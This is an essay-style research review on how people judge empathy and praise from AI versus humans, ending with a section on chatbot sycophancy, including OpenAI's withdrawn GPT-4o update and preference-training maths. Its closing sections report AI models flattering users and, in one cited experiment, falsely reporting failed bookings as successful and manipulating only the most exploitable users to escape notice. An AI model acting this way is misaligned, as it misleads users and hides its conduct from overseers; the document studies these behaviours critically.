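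Rubin and colleagues also found that people gave a supposedly human reply lower ratings for empathy and support if they suspected on their own that the writer had used AI.

Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated the first study with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 272 participants after exclusions. The label's effect was somewhat larger than in the original for empathy (0.47) and somewhat smaller for warmth and trust (0.37). People who believed their partner was human rated warmth and trust at about 78 out of 100, and those who believed it was an AI rated them at about 70, so people were fairly content even with the AI label. The label again mattered least for understanding. Suspicion of AI help had no clear effect this time, though a sample of this size could easily miss one. The label effect therefore looks solid, while the effect of suspicion is less certain.

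### Waiting for a human reader

Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. Nautilus reports that 40 per cent were willing to wait up to two years for the human, while 60 per cent preferred the chatbot. Those who chose the human said they wanted someone who could truly understand them, share their feelings and care about them. Those who chose the AI mainly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

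An earlier version of the paper, *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, reports that the length of the wait made no difference. A two-year wait ought to put off more people than a short one, so it is hard to take participants' willingness to wait that long literally. Few can have expected a reply from an online study two years later. Their choice is probably better evidence of what they value than of what they would do when upset.

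In another study, some participants chose to wait for a human to read their story even though the human would not reply. They would get no advice or kind words, so they seem to have wanted somebody to know what had happened to them.

### Choosing a human, preferring the machine's words

In all these label experiments, some participants were wrong about who had written to them. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, told everyone the truth. Their participants imagined a series of events, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. For each event, they chose a card from either a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI", then read a reply that really came from that source. Students working for the researchers wrote the human replies, and GPT-4o wrote the AI replies.

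On average, people chose the human deck 57 per cent of the time in the first study and between 58 and 62 per cent in the next three. Yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathic and felt more heard when reading them. The gap was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale in the first two studies. It fell to about 0.2 in the third, where the human replies came from trained crisis responders and other people whose writing had already impressed raters. Much of the AI's advantage in the first two studies was therefore over average human writers.

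In the fourth study, a stranger or GPT-4o wrote new replies to participants' own experiences. The result was the same, with a gap of about a quarter of a point. But participants rated an AI reply only when they had asked for one, so they were already willing to hear from a machine. The human writers were also strangers. These results don't show that a message from GPT-4o would comfort the bereaved woman more than one from her brother.

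Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, report an advantage for the AI label itself. Their participants imagined arriving late for work at a university bookshop because of a traffic jam, and heard a recording of a supervisor being rude about it. They wrote down what had happened and then heard a supportive message. Everyone heard the same message, but some believed it came from a coworker and others believed it came from an AI. Those who believed it came from an AI worried less about what the supporter thought of them (3.0 on a five-point scale, against 3.45) and felt less anxious and stressed. A second experiment found the same effects when the human supporter was a stranger on a support hotline.

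In two later experiments, participants told a chatbot about a bad encounter they had had. The researchers introduced it to some participants as a chatbot and to others as a hotline worker. People who knew it was a chatbot were more likely to find it more empathic than they had expected. Their expectations were low. In a pilot study, people rated the capacity for empathy they expected from humans at 6.4 out of 7, and from AI at 2.7.

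### Do the findings conflict?

The experiments differ in who wrote the replies and in whether the readers knew it.

| Experiments | Who wrote the reply | Was the label true? |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | An AI or a human | For some readers |
| Rubin and colleagues, label studies | Always an AI | Only when it was "AI" |
| Wenger and colleagues | An AI or a human, as the reader chose | Always |
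| Raveendhran and Foulk, studies 1 and 2 | One script for everybody | No, the supporter was imaginary |
| Raveendhran and Foulk, studies 4 and 5 | Always an AI | Only when it was "AI" |
| Raveendhran and Foulk, studies 3 and 6 | An AI or a human | Always |

The findings of Rubin and colleagues and Wenger and colleagues are compatible. Rubin's team held the words constant and found that an AI label made people value a reply less. Wenger's participants compared AI and human replies that had different wording and truthful labels, so a well-written AI reply could lose some value because of its label and still be preferred. Both teams also found that many people want a human. Most choices went to the human when either reply would come equally fast, but only a minority did when choosing the human meant waiting. *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review whose four authors include members of both teams,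 accepts both effects and calls them "dueling".

The finding about expectations is also compatible with Rubin's, because people can judge an AI to be less empathic than a human but more empathic than they expected. Similarly, a father may be more surprised by how good his six-year-old's drawing is than by how good an architect's is, and still think the architect's is better.

The findings conflict on how people feel afterwards. The human label produced fewer negative emotions in Rubin and colleagues' studies, but the AI label did in the bookshop experiments. The most likely explanation is embarrassment. A story about being told off by your boss might make you look bad, so it helps if the listener's opinion doesn't count. Rubin's participants could choose any emotional experience, and many probably had nothing to be ashamed of. But nobody has tested this explanation directly by comparing the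 two labels on replies to both embarrassing and innocent stories.

The AI's advantage also shrank when Raveendhran and Foulk used real human supporters. People who talked to the AI still feared judgement less, but they were no less anxious, stressed or upset than people who talked to a human, and they didn't rate the support as more effective. The claim that AI support improves well-being therefore rests mainly on the results with imaginary supporters, and on a statistical link between less fear of judgement and better mood.

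### Feeling recognised and being recognised

Feeling recognised is a state of the person who reads a message, while being recognised requires somebody else to think that person matters. The two usually go together, but in Rubin and colleagues' experiments, people who believed they had a human partner felt more warmth, trust and respect, although the partner did not exist. People can also be recognised without feeling it. A tired nurse may read a patient's notes twice and move his bed nearer the window but hardly speak to him, and he may never know how much thought she gave him.

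High ratings, and the lower ratings under an AI label, are therefore evidence of what people want and what they believe they are getting, not of whether an AI recognises people.

Much of what these people want fits the attitude view. The label made the most difference to sharing and caring, which seem to need a mind that takes the person to matter. The people who waited for a silent reader are even better evidence, because that reader would do nothing for them that they could rate. Defenders of the conduct view, which holds that respect is reliable treatment, can reply that many people are wrong about what respect is. That is possible, but defenders then have to explain why these people should not mind discovering that nobody read their story.

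The ratings of the words themselves give the conduct view some support. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the AI's replies focused on what the person felt, as a good listener does. This support is weak because each person rated only one message, and people may also rate flattery highly. Wenger and colleagues also report that the AI did not reliably outscore good human writers on how authentic a reply felt or how connected people felt to its writer.

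It is harder to tell whether the reduced fear of judgement involves recognition. On Ikäheimo's definition, recognition counts only if the person who receives it takes the other to be a relevant judge. If people confide in the AI more comfortably because they don't take it to be one, its bad opinion can't hurt them, but its good opinion can't do much for them either. The relief is real, and it may be what someone needs most after a humiliating day at work, but it comes from a break from other people's judgement and not from being recognised.

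### Knowledge or prejudice?

If a language model doesn't care about the bereaved woman, she corrects a mistake when she values "I'm so sorry" less after learning that the model wrote it. But she might also value anything written by a machine less, whatever it says. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' preference for humans may be part of a general aversion to algorithms.

If people have a general aversion to AI, an AI label should also lower ratings where caring doesn't matter, and sometimes it does. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran experiments with 4,976 people and found that the label made headlines seem less accurate, even when they were true or written by a human. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, an AI label lowered ratings of the advice's reliability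 as much as ratings of its empathy. Advice attributed to a human working with AI was rated no higher than advice attributed to AI alone. That looks more like prejudice against AI than a judgement about who cared.

It isn't conclusive, because a reader who can't check medical advice has some reason to consider its source. Rubin and colleagues' results also suggest that participants weren't simply expressing a dislike of machines. Someone who disliked machines would give them lower ratings for understanding as well as for caring, but these participants hardly lowered their ratings for understanding.

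Recipients of a message could also be compared with bystanders who only read it. If the label matters because people want somebody to care about them, it should matter less to bystanders, who aren't asking for anything. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had 641 people judge advice to a friend whose relationship was in trouble, and expected the AI label to lower their ratings. It had little effect, and people preferred the AI's advice whatever the label. A second experiment with 500 people led to the same conclusion. The participants in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' studies were bystanders too, and they still found the AI more compassionate after learning which replies it had written. This fits the idea that recipients learn something from the label that matters to them. But these experiments also used different texts and questions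 from Rubin's. A proper test would show the same replies to recipients and bystanders.

People's beliefs about effort suggest that the label effect comes from prejudice, or at least confusion. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, one explanation of the effect is that people value empathy partly because it takes the other person's time and attention, as when a friend gives up an evening to sit with you. But Wenger and colleagues' participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. They may have meant only that a human would have needed a long time to write such replies. If they meant it literally, they overestimated the AI's effort.

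Like the studies of automated decisions, these experiments do not compare the AI with a careless human. Researchers could tell some readers that a person had sent them a stock reply without finishing their story. If those readers still preferred the person to an AI, it would be hard to argue that they were responding to being recognised, since the person had not recognised them either.

Even this wouldn't show whether readers are right to value an AI's "I care" less. They are right only if the AI doesn't care, which ratings can't establish.

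### Recognition before empathy in the clinic

Some patients already receive comforting words from a machine. Wenger and colleagues describe a study in which health professionals compared physicians' answers to questions on an internet forum with an AI's answers, without knowing which were which. They preferred the AI's answers in 78.6 per cent of 585 cases and found them more empathetic. The people who had asked the questions did not judge the answers.

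*The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, an article in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, argues that such comparisons leave out something more basic than empathy. Clinics are adopting "empathic AI" to take over some communication with patients. The article holds that a good clinical encounter needs recognition in Hegel's sense, and that honesty and respect for a patient's autonomy depend on it. Recognition plausibly does come first. A doctor who asks for consent to an operation already accepts that the patient has the authority to refuse, and she can do that without sharing any of his feelings. If she wept with him and then operated without asking, she would not be respecting him, however much empathy she felt.

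The article argues that patients are justified in expecting mutual recognition from whoever treats them. Chatbots can't meet this expectation, but their designers make them imitate how people express recognition. The article calls the result an "alienating absurdity". A patient is entitled to be taken seriously where he is treated, and he hears what someone who took him seriously would say, but nobody is taking him seriously. The label experiments don't refute this argument, because showing that patients liked what they got doesn't settle what they may rightly expect.

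The best reply starts from the patient's needs. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, acknowledges serious pitfalls but argues that people can benefit from empathy they believe to be simulated, and that an AI can express it without some of the biases that affect humans. Wenger and colleagues found evidence for the first claim, since their participants knew the source and still felt heard. A patient who is ashamed of his drinking may also find it easier to tell a machine. The AI should often be compared with a doctor who has eight minutes for him, or with no doctor at all.

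This reply shows that a chatbot can do patients good, which is compatible with the Hastings article. It answers the charge of absurdity only if patients don't expect recognition from the chatbot, which depends on how the clinic uses it. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that the capacities an "empathic" system needs depend on its purpose. A program that explains a blood test needs much less than one that replaces a therapist. The Hastings argument is strongest against a program that replaces a therapist, because the conversation is then most of the treatment and the patient may come to rely on it as a relationship.

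For the blood test, the clinic could avoid most of the problem by changing the chatbot's wording. Rubin and colleagues found that replies that show understanding lose almost nothing when labelled as AI, so the chatbot has little to gain by claiming to share the patient's fear. It could say that many people find this result frightening, explain what the number means, and ask what he most wants to know. It could also tell him when his doctor will ring. If the clinic has used the chatbot to replace that call, better wording won't help, because no one will be left to give him the recognition he is entitled to expect.

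## A chatbot's comments on a student's essay

Praise for an essay has to be earned, unlike kind words to a frightened patient. It is a form of what Honneth calls esteem, the recognition of what a particular person has achieved, and is close to Darwall's appraisal respect. Students now ask chatbots to comment on their work, and the comments often include praise. Whether that praise amounts to esteem depends on what makes a teacher's praise worth having.

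### Comments that need a relationship

Corbin, Tai and Flenady (2025), in *Understanding the place and value of GenAI feedback*, argue that a teacher's feedback gets much of its value from the relationship between teacher and student. They combine Honneth's theory with that of the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who distinguishes what people take themselves to be from the status they actually have. A student may think of herself as a good critical thinker, but on Brandom's account she has that status only if teachers and peers recognise it. A teacher's status as an expert likewise depends partly on students' recognition. By handing in an essay, the student grants the teacher the authority to judge it. The teacher treats her as someone who can meet the standards of the subject. He also lets her assess his judgement, since she can tell whether he read the essay carefully.

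Corbin and his co-authors call feedback "recognitive" when it passes between two parties who are capable of this relationship, and "extra-recognitive" when its source can't recognise anyone, however accurate the feedback is. By this definition, everything a chatbot writes is extra-recognitive. A teacher who merely ticks each paragraph still gives recognitive feedback, but he gives it badly, because he ignores the effort of a student who has accepted his authority.

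The definition depends on who is commenting, so it rules out esteem from a machine no matter what it writes. But Corbin and colleagues also say that some tasks, such as checking grammar and citations, don't need a relationship. This suggests it would be more useful to ask whether a comment would lose anything if a chatbot wrote it.

Suppose a first-year history student writes a paragraph arguing that the Black Death made English peasants better off. Labourers were scarce after 1349, she says, so landlords bid up their wages, and Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers in 1351 to hold wages down. She might get any of these comments:

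| Comment | Would it lose anything if a chatbot wrote it? |
|---|---|
| "Your footnote for the Statute has no page number." | No |
| "Wages rose, but peasants were better off only if prices rose less." | No, the gap in the argument is there whoever points it out |
| "Using the Statute as evidence that wages were rising is clever." | Perhaps, because praise depends partly on who is judging |
| "In October you listed facts. Here you make them support a case." | Perhaps, though a chatbot with both essays could notice the change |
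| "I know how long a paragraph like this takes. Well done." | Yes, because a chatbot doesn't know this from experience |

The comment about prices is probably the most useful to her, and it is purely informational. The comment about the time it took best fits Corbin and colleagues' argument that a chatbot's congratulations lack the significance of those from a person who has also worked hard and struggled to learn. They also write in a HERDSA blog post, *Why We Still Need Teachers*, that AI cannot genuinely acknowledge a student's effort because it cannot expend effort itself. This is persuasive about effort, but the praise for her use of the Statute is about her argument, and someone who found such arguments easy could still see that it was a good one.

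In a 2026 paper, the three authors went further and claimed that recognition is "the mechanism by which information acquires pedagogical force" (quoted in Glessmer, *Currently reading Corbin et al. (2026)*). They mean that students act on a comment only if they treat it as a reason to revise or rethink, and that they treat it that way because of their relationship with the person who wrote it. This is partly a claim about how students behave, so evidence can count for or against it.

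### How students respond to teachers and chatbots

Thomson, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond artificial encouragement*, had experienced teachers and ChatGPT-4 mark the same essays by 15 first-year trainee teachers. ChatGPT consistently gave higher grades. It gave a credit to an essay the teachers had failed (two grades higher) and a high distinction to one they had given a pass (three grades higher). Nine of the students then compared the two sets of comments in a survey. Eight agreed that ChatGPT's feedback was supportive, but only two found it valuable overall. Three thought they could act on it, while all nine thought they could act on the teachers' feedback. The researchers call this the "praise paradox", in which uniform encouragement made the feedback seem less valuable.

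The sample is tiny. The researchers had also asked ChatGPT for supportive comments that emphasised strengths, and they acknowledge that this probably made its praise and grades more generous. The students could see that a teacher disagreed with ChatGPT, but a student who had only the chatbot's comments might have believed them. So the study is better evidence of how people react when they discover that praise was undeserved than of how chatbots have to behave.

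*Comparing Generative AI and teacher feedback* (Henderson, Bearman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent comparison, a survey of 6,960 students at four Australian universities. According to Student Voice's *Students use Generative AI for feedback, but trust teachers more*, all of them used AI for their studies in some way. About half had asked it for feedback, and 3,328 of these compared its feedback with teachers' feedback. According to Open Forum's *How students use* (2025), students found the two about equally helpful (84 per cent for AI and 82 per cent for teachers), but 90 per cent considered teachers' feedback trustworthy and only 60 per cent said this of AI feedback.

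Despite the near tie on helpfulness, students were much more enthusiastic about teachers' feedback. In results from the same project, Monash University's *Riding the Tiger of AI Feedback* reports that 60 per cent of students found teachers' feedback "very helpful" and 41 per cent found it "very trustworthy", compared with 24 and 9 per cent for AI feedback. Trusting feedback is not the same as valuing someone's esteem, since students also worried about factual errors. But one student was sceptical because the AI "appears to confirm some thoughts I have", which is a reason to discount its praise in particular.

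The survey dates from late 2024, when few students had used a chatbot that could draw on their own course materials. Buckingham Shum and Girdler (2025), in *GenAI vs teachers*, repeat the researchers' warning that such systems could significantly change students' views. A later study, *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026), showed no significant difference in trust between AI and educator feedback, and learners found the AI feedback more motivating.

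Students' use of feedback is better evidence for the 2026 claim about pedagogical force than their ratings of it. In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) gave 148 people comments on their work during a coding tutorial. An AI wrote all the comments, but the researchers told some participants that a human teaching assistant had written them. Those who believed this spent longer on the tutorial than people who knew the comments came from an AI and waited equally long for them. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations, though it narrowly missed the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance. Nearly half of those told about the assistant didn't believe it, and these doubters wrote simpler code than people who were told the feedback came from an AI.

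In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) also found that people's work depended on who they expected to judge it. They paid 208 people to write captions for pictures and offered bonuses for the best ones. People who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions than those who expected a human (251 characters on average, against 229) but spent less time on each. For a given length, their captions were also worse. People seem to take more care when they expect a person to read the result, as Corbin and colleagues would predict.

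But recognition can't be the only thing that gets students to act on comments. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of presenting AI comments to 13,037 students. When students only received the comments, the estimated probability that they took them up was 14.1 per cent. It was 26.2 per cent when the software prompted them to choose suggestions, judge whether these were relevant, and discuss them with the AI, without a teacher taking part. The groups took their courses at different times, so other changes may have contributed to the difference.

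### Why a machine's praise might be worth less

A student learns very little from praise that nearly everyone gets. Suppose that half the essays in a class are good, and that a chatbot calls 95 per cent of the good essays and 85 per cent of the weak ones "thoughtful". A student who gets this comment can conclude that her essay has a 53 per cent chance of being good (95 out of 180), when she would have guessed 50 per cent without it. Praise from a more selective teacher is more informative. If he uses the word for 40 per cent of the good essays and 5 per cent of the weak ones, the chance rises to 89 per cent (40 out of 45).

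In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured how selectively recent models give praise. They estimated how much praise each contribution deserved, given its quality and what one would expect of the person who made it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, deserved praise was nearly 200 times greater in the top tenth of cases than in the bottom tenth, but the praise it gave was only about four times greater. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised too much in 42 per cent of its replies about moral reasoning, but in under 1 per cent of those about chemistry. An essay on the Black Death is probably closer to moral reasoning than to chemistry, because it has no answer key. Adding the question "What do you think?" raised GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise from 7 to 15 per cent, and a student who wants feedback is likely to ask something similar.

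Generous comments don't always come with generous marks. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) compared 18 models with human raters on 1,000 essays, and 12 of the models gave lower scores on average. The models' scores also varied less, with 97 per cent of them at 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85 per cent of the human scores. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites research on psychology essays in which the machine gave weak work higher marks than instructors did and strong work lower marks. That is a serious fault in a source of esteem, because the best students get less credit than they earned.

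Better design could fix much of this. Developers and universities could stop asking for a supportive tone, show the model essays that examiners have already marked, and stretch its scores to match the human range. But stretching the scores would not correct the order in which the model ranks essays. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that the scores of 12 AI graders correlated with human scores at .47 to .56. Squared, these figures mean that the AI scores accounted for between about a fifth and a third of the variation in the human ones. Models would have to judge better as well as flatter less, and there is no obvious reason they couldn't.

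Another reason to discount a chatbot's praise is that it has no accomplishments or reputation. The history student would rather hear that her argument is clever from a historian who has published on medieval wages than from her flatmate. Similarly, Corbin and colleagues say that comments from fellow students often fail because students don't accept each other's authority, not because their peers know too little.

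But a good judge doesn't always need accomplishments of the same kind. Many respected editors have never written a novel, and writers value their praise because they have often been right about other books. A chatbot could earn a similar reputation if a university published how often its verdicts matched those of experienced examiners. The university would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model, since Sunkavalli found that a new version can differ from the old one in how severely it marks and how well it agrees with human markers.

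A record of good judgement would still not make the chatbot a historian. In Honneth's theory, esteem comes from people who share an endeavour and value what someone contributes to it. A historian who praises the student's argument treats her, in a small way, as someone who does history too. Engineers can't build that standing into a model, because it depends on historians treating the model as a colleague. It is hard to say what would justify them in that.

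A chatbot also risks nothing when it judges an essay. If a teacher calls a poor essay brilliant, he may have to defend the mark to a second examiner, and if he recommends the student for a master's degree, he risks his reputation. This gives him a reason to be careful. Testing could instead give people a reason to trust a chatbot's judgment, just as they trust a kitchen scale because someone has checked it.

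Corbin and colleagues also care about risk because teacher and student are each open to the other's judgement. Testing can't supply this. Fining the developer for bad marks wouldn't help either, because the developer would bear the risk, not the chatbot. A chatbot told to be supportive is also no freer to withhold praise than Hegel's slave was. Removing that instruction would make the praise more informative, but the chatbot would still have nothing to lose.

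### Assessment without a relationship

Anonymous marking is a problem for the view that esteem needs a relationship. Many universities hide students' names so that examiners can't favour people they know. The history student's examiner has never seen her October essay and will probably never meet her. Yet few people would think less of a top mark for this reason, and she may value it more than her own teacher's praise because the examiner can't have given it to be kind to her.

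Corbin and colleagues could reply that the examiner is still capable of recognising her, which is all their definition requires. But then the mark's value doesn't come from an actual relationship, and the examiner's competence and place among historians seem to matter more. The reply also fits poorly with their 2026 paper, in which, Glessmer reports, they count generic comments that ignore a student's individual path as "under-recognition". An anonymous examiner has to ignore that path. One trainee teacher in Thomson and colleagues' study preferred a teacher who knows "how far I've come", and an anonymous examiner can't know that either. Students can reasonably want both an impartial mark and a teacher who notices their progress, but they may have to get them from different people.

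Useful criticism needs a relationship even less. Morris and Maes cite an analysis of 41 studies that found no significant overall difference in learning between AI and human feedback. They also cite an experiment by Anastasiya Lipnevich and Jeffrey Smith in which detailed comments improved students' essays whether students thought the comments came from an instructor or a computer. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) analysed 2,988 appraisals by 283 Estonian students who used AI feedback for a semester. The students found it helpful more often than not. About a tenth considered it unhelpful, and more did so towards the end of the semester.

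Open Forum reports that one student in the Australian survey valued AI for answering "stupid questions that I'm too ashamed to ask my teacher". The vulnerability that makes a teacher's praise matter can also keep students from asking questions, probably most often those who are already unsure of themselves. If the history student doesn't know what a statute is, she may prefer to find out from a chatbot before her teacher reads the paragraph. Corbin and colleagues welcome this use, describing the chatbot as a "sandbox" where students can try repeatedly and build confidence before they turn to teachers and peers. Students answered the survey only once, so the results can't show whether those who practise with a chatbot later approach their teachers more or less often.

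A machine may also help convey esteem that comes from someone else. The top student in a multiple-choice exam is right to be proud of her score, even though the scanner that marked it doesn't admire her, because the university chose the questions and puts the result on her record. A chatbot's mark for an essay could work in the same way if the university had tested the chatbot against its own examiners and adopted the mark as its own. The university would also need someone who could answer a student in Thomson and colleagues' study who had passed with the AI, failed with the teacher and asked which was right.

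## Advice that flatters: users as optimization targets

If a chatbot praises a student's weak essay, she will usually learn the truth when her teacher marks it, but someone who asks a chatbot about a family quarrel has no teacher to correct its answer. Suppose a man told his brother he was ill, missed the brother's birthday dinner and went to a football match. His brother saw him there on television and hasn't spoken to him since. The man asks a chatbot whether his brother is overreacting. It could reply that he needed an evening to himself and that family should understand, or that the lie probably hurt his brother more than the missed dinner and an apology might help. Many people would enjoy the first reply more, and developers train chatbots partly on what people enjoy.

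### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then answered most questions in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that the new version's replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It added in a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

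OpenAI had not intended to reward flattery. Several reward signals score the model's replies in the last stage of training, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

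OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the version also seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the users' response and released the version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

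The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, choices between replies and patterns of use, the same kind of evidence as the new training signal. A reply that people like but that is bad for them will pass a test of what they like. The only warning that didn't depend on users' approval came from the expert testers.

By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

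### From a small preference to constant flattery

OpenAI hasn't published the figures behind the update, but the standard three-step method of training on human preferences shows how a mild liking for flattery can have a large effect.

People first compare pairs of replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each reply a score, r, so that differences between scores predict people's choices:

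P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the higher-scoring reply's chance rises towards 100 per cent as the gap between the scores grows.

Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to write replies with high scores without straying too far from how it wrote before. In the ideal case, this gives:

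new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

The number β sets how firmly training holds the chatbot to its old behaviour. A smaller β gives the scores more weight. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the same formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, but their β is the reciprocal of this one, so 0.1 here is 10 in their paper. They note that real training methods only approximate the formula.

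Suppose that 60 out of 100 people prefer the flattering reply about the brother and 40 prefer the frank one. A reward model that fits these preferences scores the flattering reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. A chatbot that was equally likely to give either reply before training will then flatter about 98 per cent of the time.

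| β | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Chatbot flatters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% of the time |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |

With β at 1, the chatbot would match the split in users' preferences. As β falls, it gives nearly everyone what the majority likes. The 40 people who wanted a frank reply also get flattery, though none of them voted for it.

The result also depends on how often the chatbot flattered users before training. If it did so 0.1 per cent of the time, it would do so about 5 per cent of the time afterwards. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has very little flattery to amplify in a model that already gives the right answer with high confidence, whatever the user believes.

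A developer can get the same effect without further training by having the chatbot draft several replies and sending the one with the highest score. If it drafts six, and each is equally likely to be flattering or frank, the man gets a frank reply only when all six are frank. That happens one time in 64, so he again gets flattery about 98 per cent of the time.

### Do people really prefer flattery?

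The 60–40 split is close to the split in some real data. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how agreeable the replies were in three public collections of human comparisons. When one reply was more agreeable than the other, people chose it about 59 per cent of the time in two of the collections. In the third, Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study differences in values, they chose it only about 52 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, even that slight preference would produce agreement 73 per cent of the time.

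But much of the agreement that people preferred was not flattery, because the user was right. The man's question belongs with a harder group of cases, in which someone makes a mistaken claim about morality or about other people. The collections differ widely on these cases. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote on replies, people preferred the more agreeable reply 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, people leaned slightly against agreement. So people's taste for undeserved agreement varies, and developers can affect it by choosing whom they ask and what they ask them to judge.

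Flattery can also arise before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. In the stage before preference training, models learn to imitate example replies. By the end of that stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

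This doesn't contradict the formula, since a model that already flatters most of the time has little room to get worse. These developers also used fixed public datasets, whereas OpenAI added ratings from a product in daily use. But the finding weakens the excuse that chatbots flatter because people want them to. Developers choose the examples a model imitates, and Yang and colleagues conclude that those choices may matter more than users' preferences.

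In a 2024 experiment, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as booking a trip or talking through a personal problem. Some models learned to say that a failed booking had gone through, or to encourage a harmful habit. When only about 2 per cent of the users would reward manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. The users were simulated and the models are now old, but the experiment showed a worse possibility than the GPT-4o update, which was easy to notice because so many people received the flattery. If a system flattered only those who were most easily led, it would barely show in average ratings or most testers' impressions.

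### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how users are affected when AI models affirm their actions, and found that 11 models did so 49 per cent more often than humans. That figure appears to be in percentage points, so "49 per cent more often" understates the difference. On everyday requests for advice, people affirmed the action 39 per cent of the time, and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the models' rates were 38 to 55 points higher. The models therefore affirmed users more than twice as often as people did.

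The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these writers were, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases on average. In one example, somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". The rate ranged from 18 per cent for Google's Gemini to 79 per cent for Qwen, so a developer could already produce a useful chatbot that flattered much less than its rivals.

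Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who got affirming replies felt 25 to 62 per cent more in the right, and were 10 to 28 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of participants who got critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who got affirming ones.

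People nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Training the next model on these preferences would therefore favour the replies that did the most damage.

Telling people that an AI had written the reply didn't protect them. They thought less of the reply, as in the experiments on comforting messages, but it changed their view of the conflict just as much.

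These effects were smaller in the live conversations than in the imagined ones, and the experiments measured what people said they would do, not what they later did. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so they compared affirming replies with critical ones and included no neutral reply. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, not from flattery making them less willing.

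*Science*, which published the study, printed an exchange about it in July 2026. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the biologist Shaoshuai Meng argued that strangers' online judgements may be the wrong standard, since people flatter each other in real life too. Meng also warned that less agreeable systems might lose "the perceived empathy and usability that drive adoption" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers accepted that the right standard depends on the AI's role, and that people often expect one system to play several roles. They had used the judgements of outsiders with no stake in the conflict because many users take AI to be neutral.

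That seems the right comparison for the man and his brother. He wanted a verdict on whether his brother was overreacting, and a friend too fond of him to be honest wouldn't be much help. If he had asked for comfort, the standard would be different. One of the experiments partly answers Meng's worry about empathy. It varied warmth separately from agreement and found that a warm tone did not account for the effects. A chatbot can be kind to the man and still tell him that he was wrong. Training one to do both may be harder, because other researchers, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, found that training models to be warm can make them more sycophantic.

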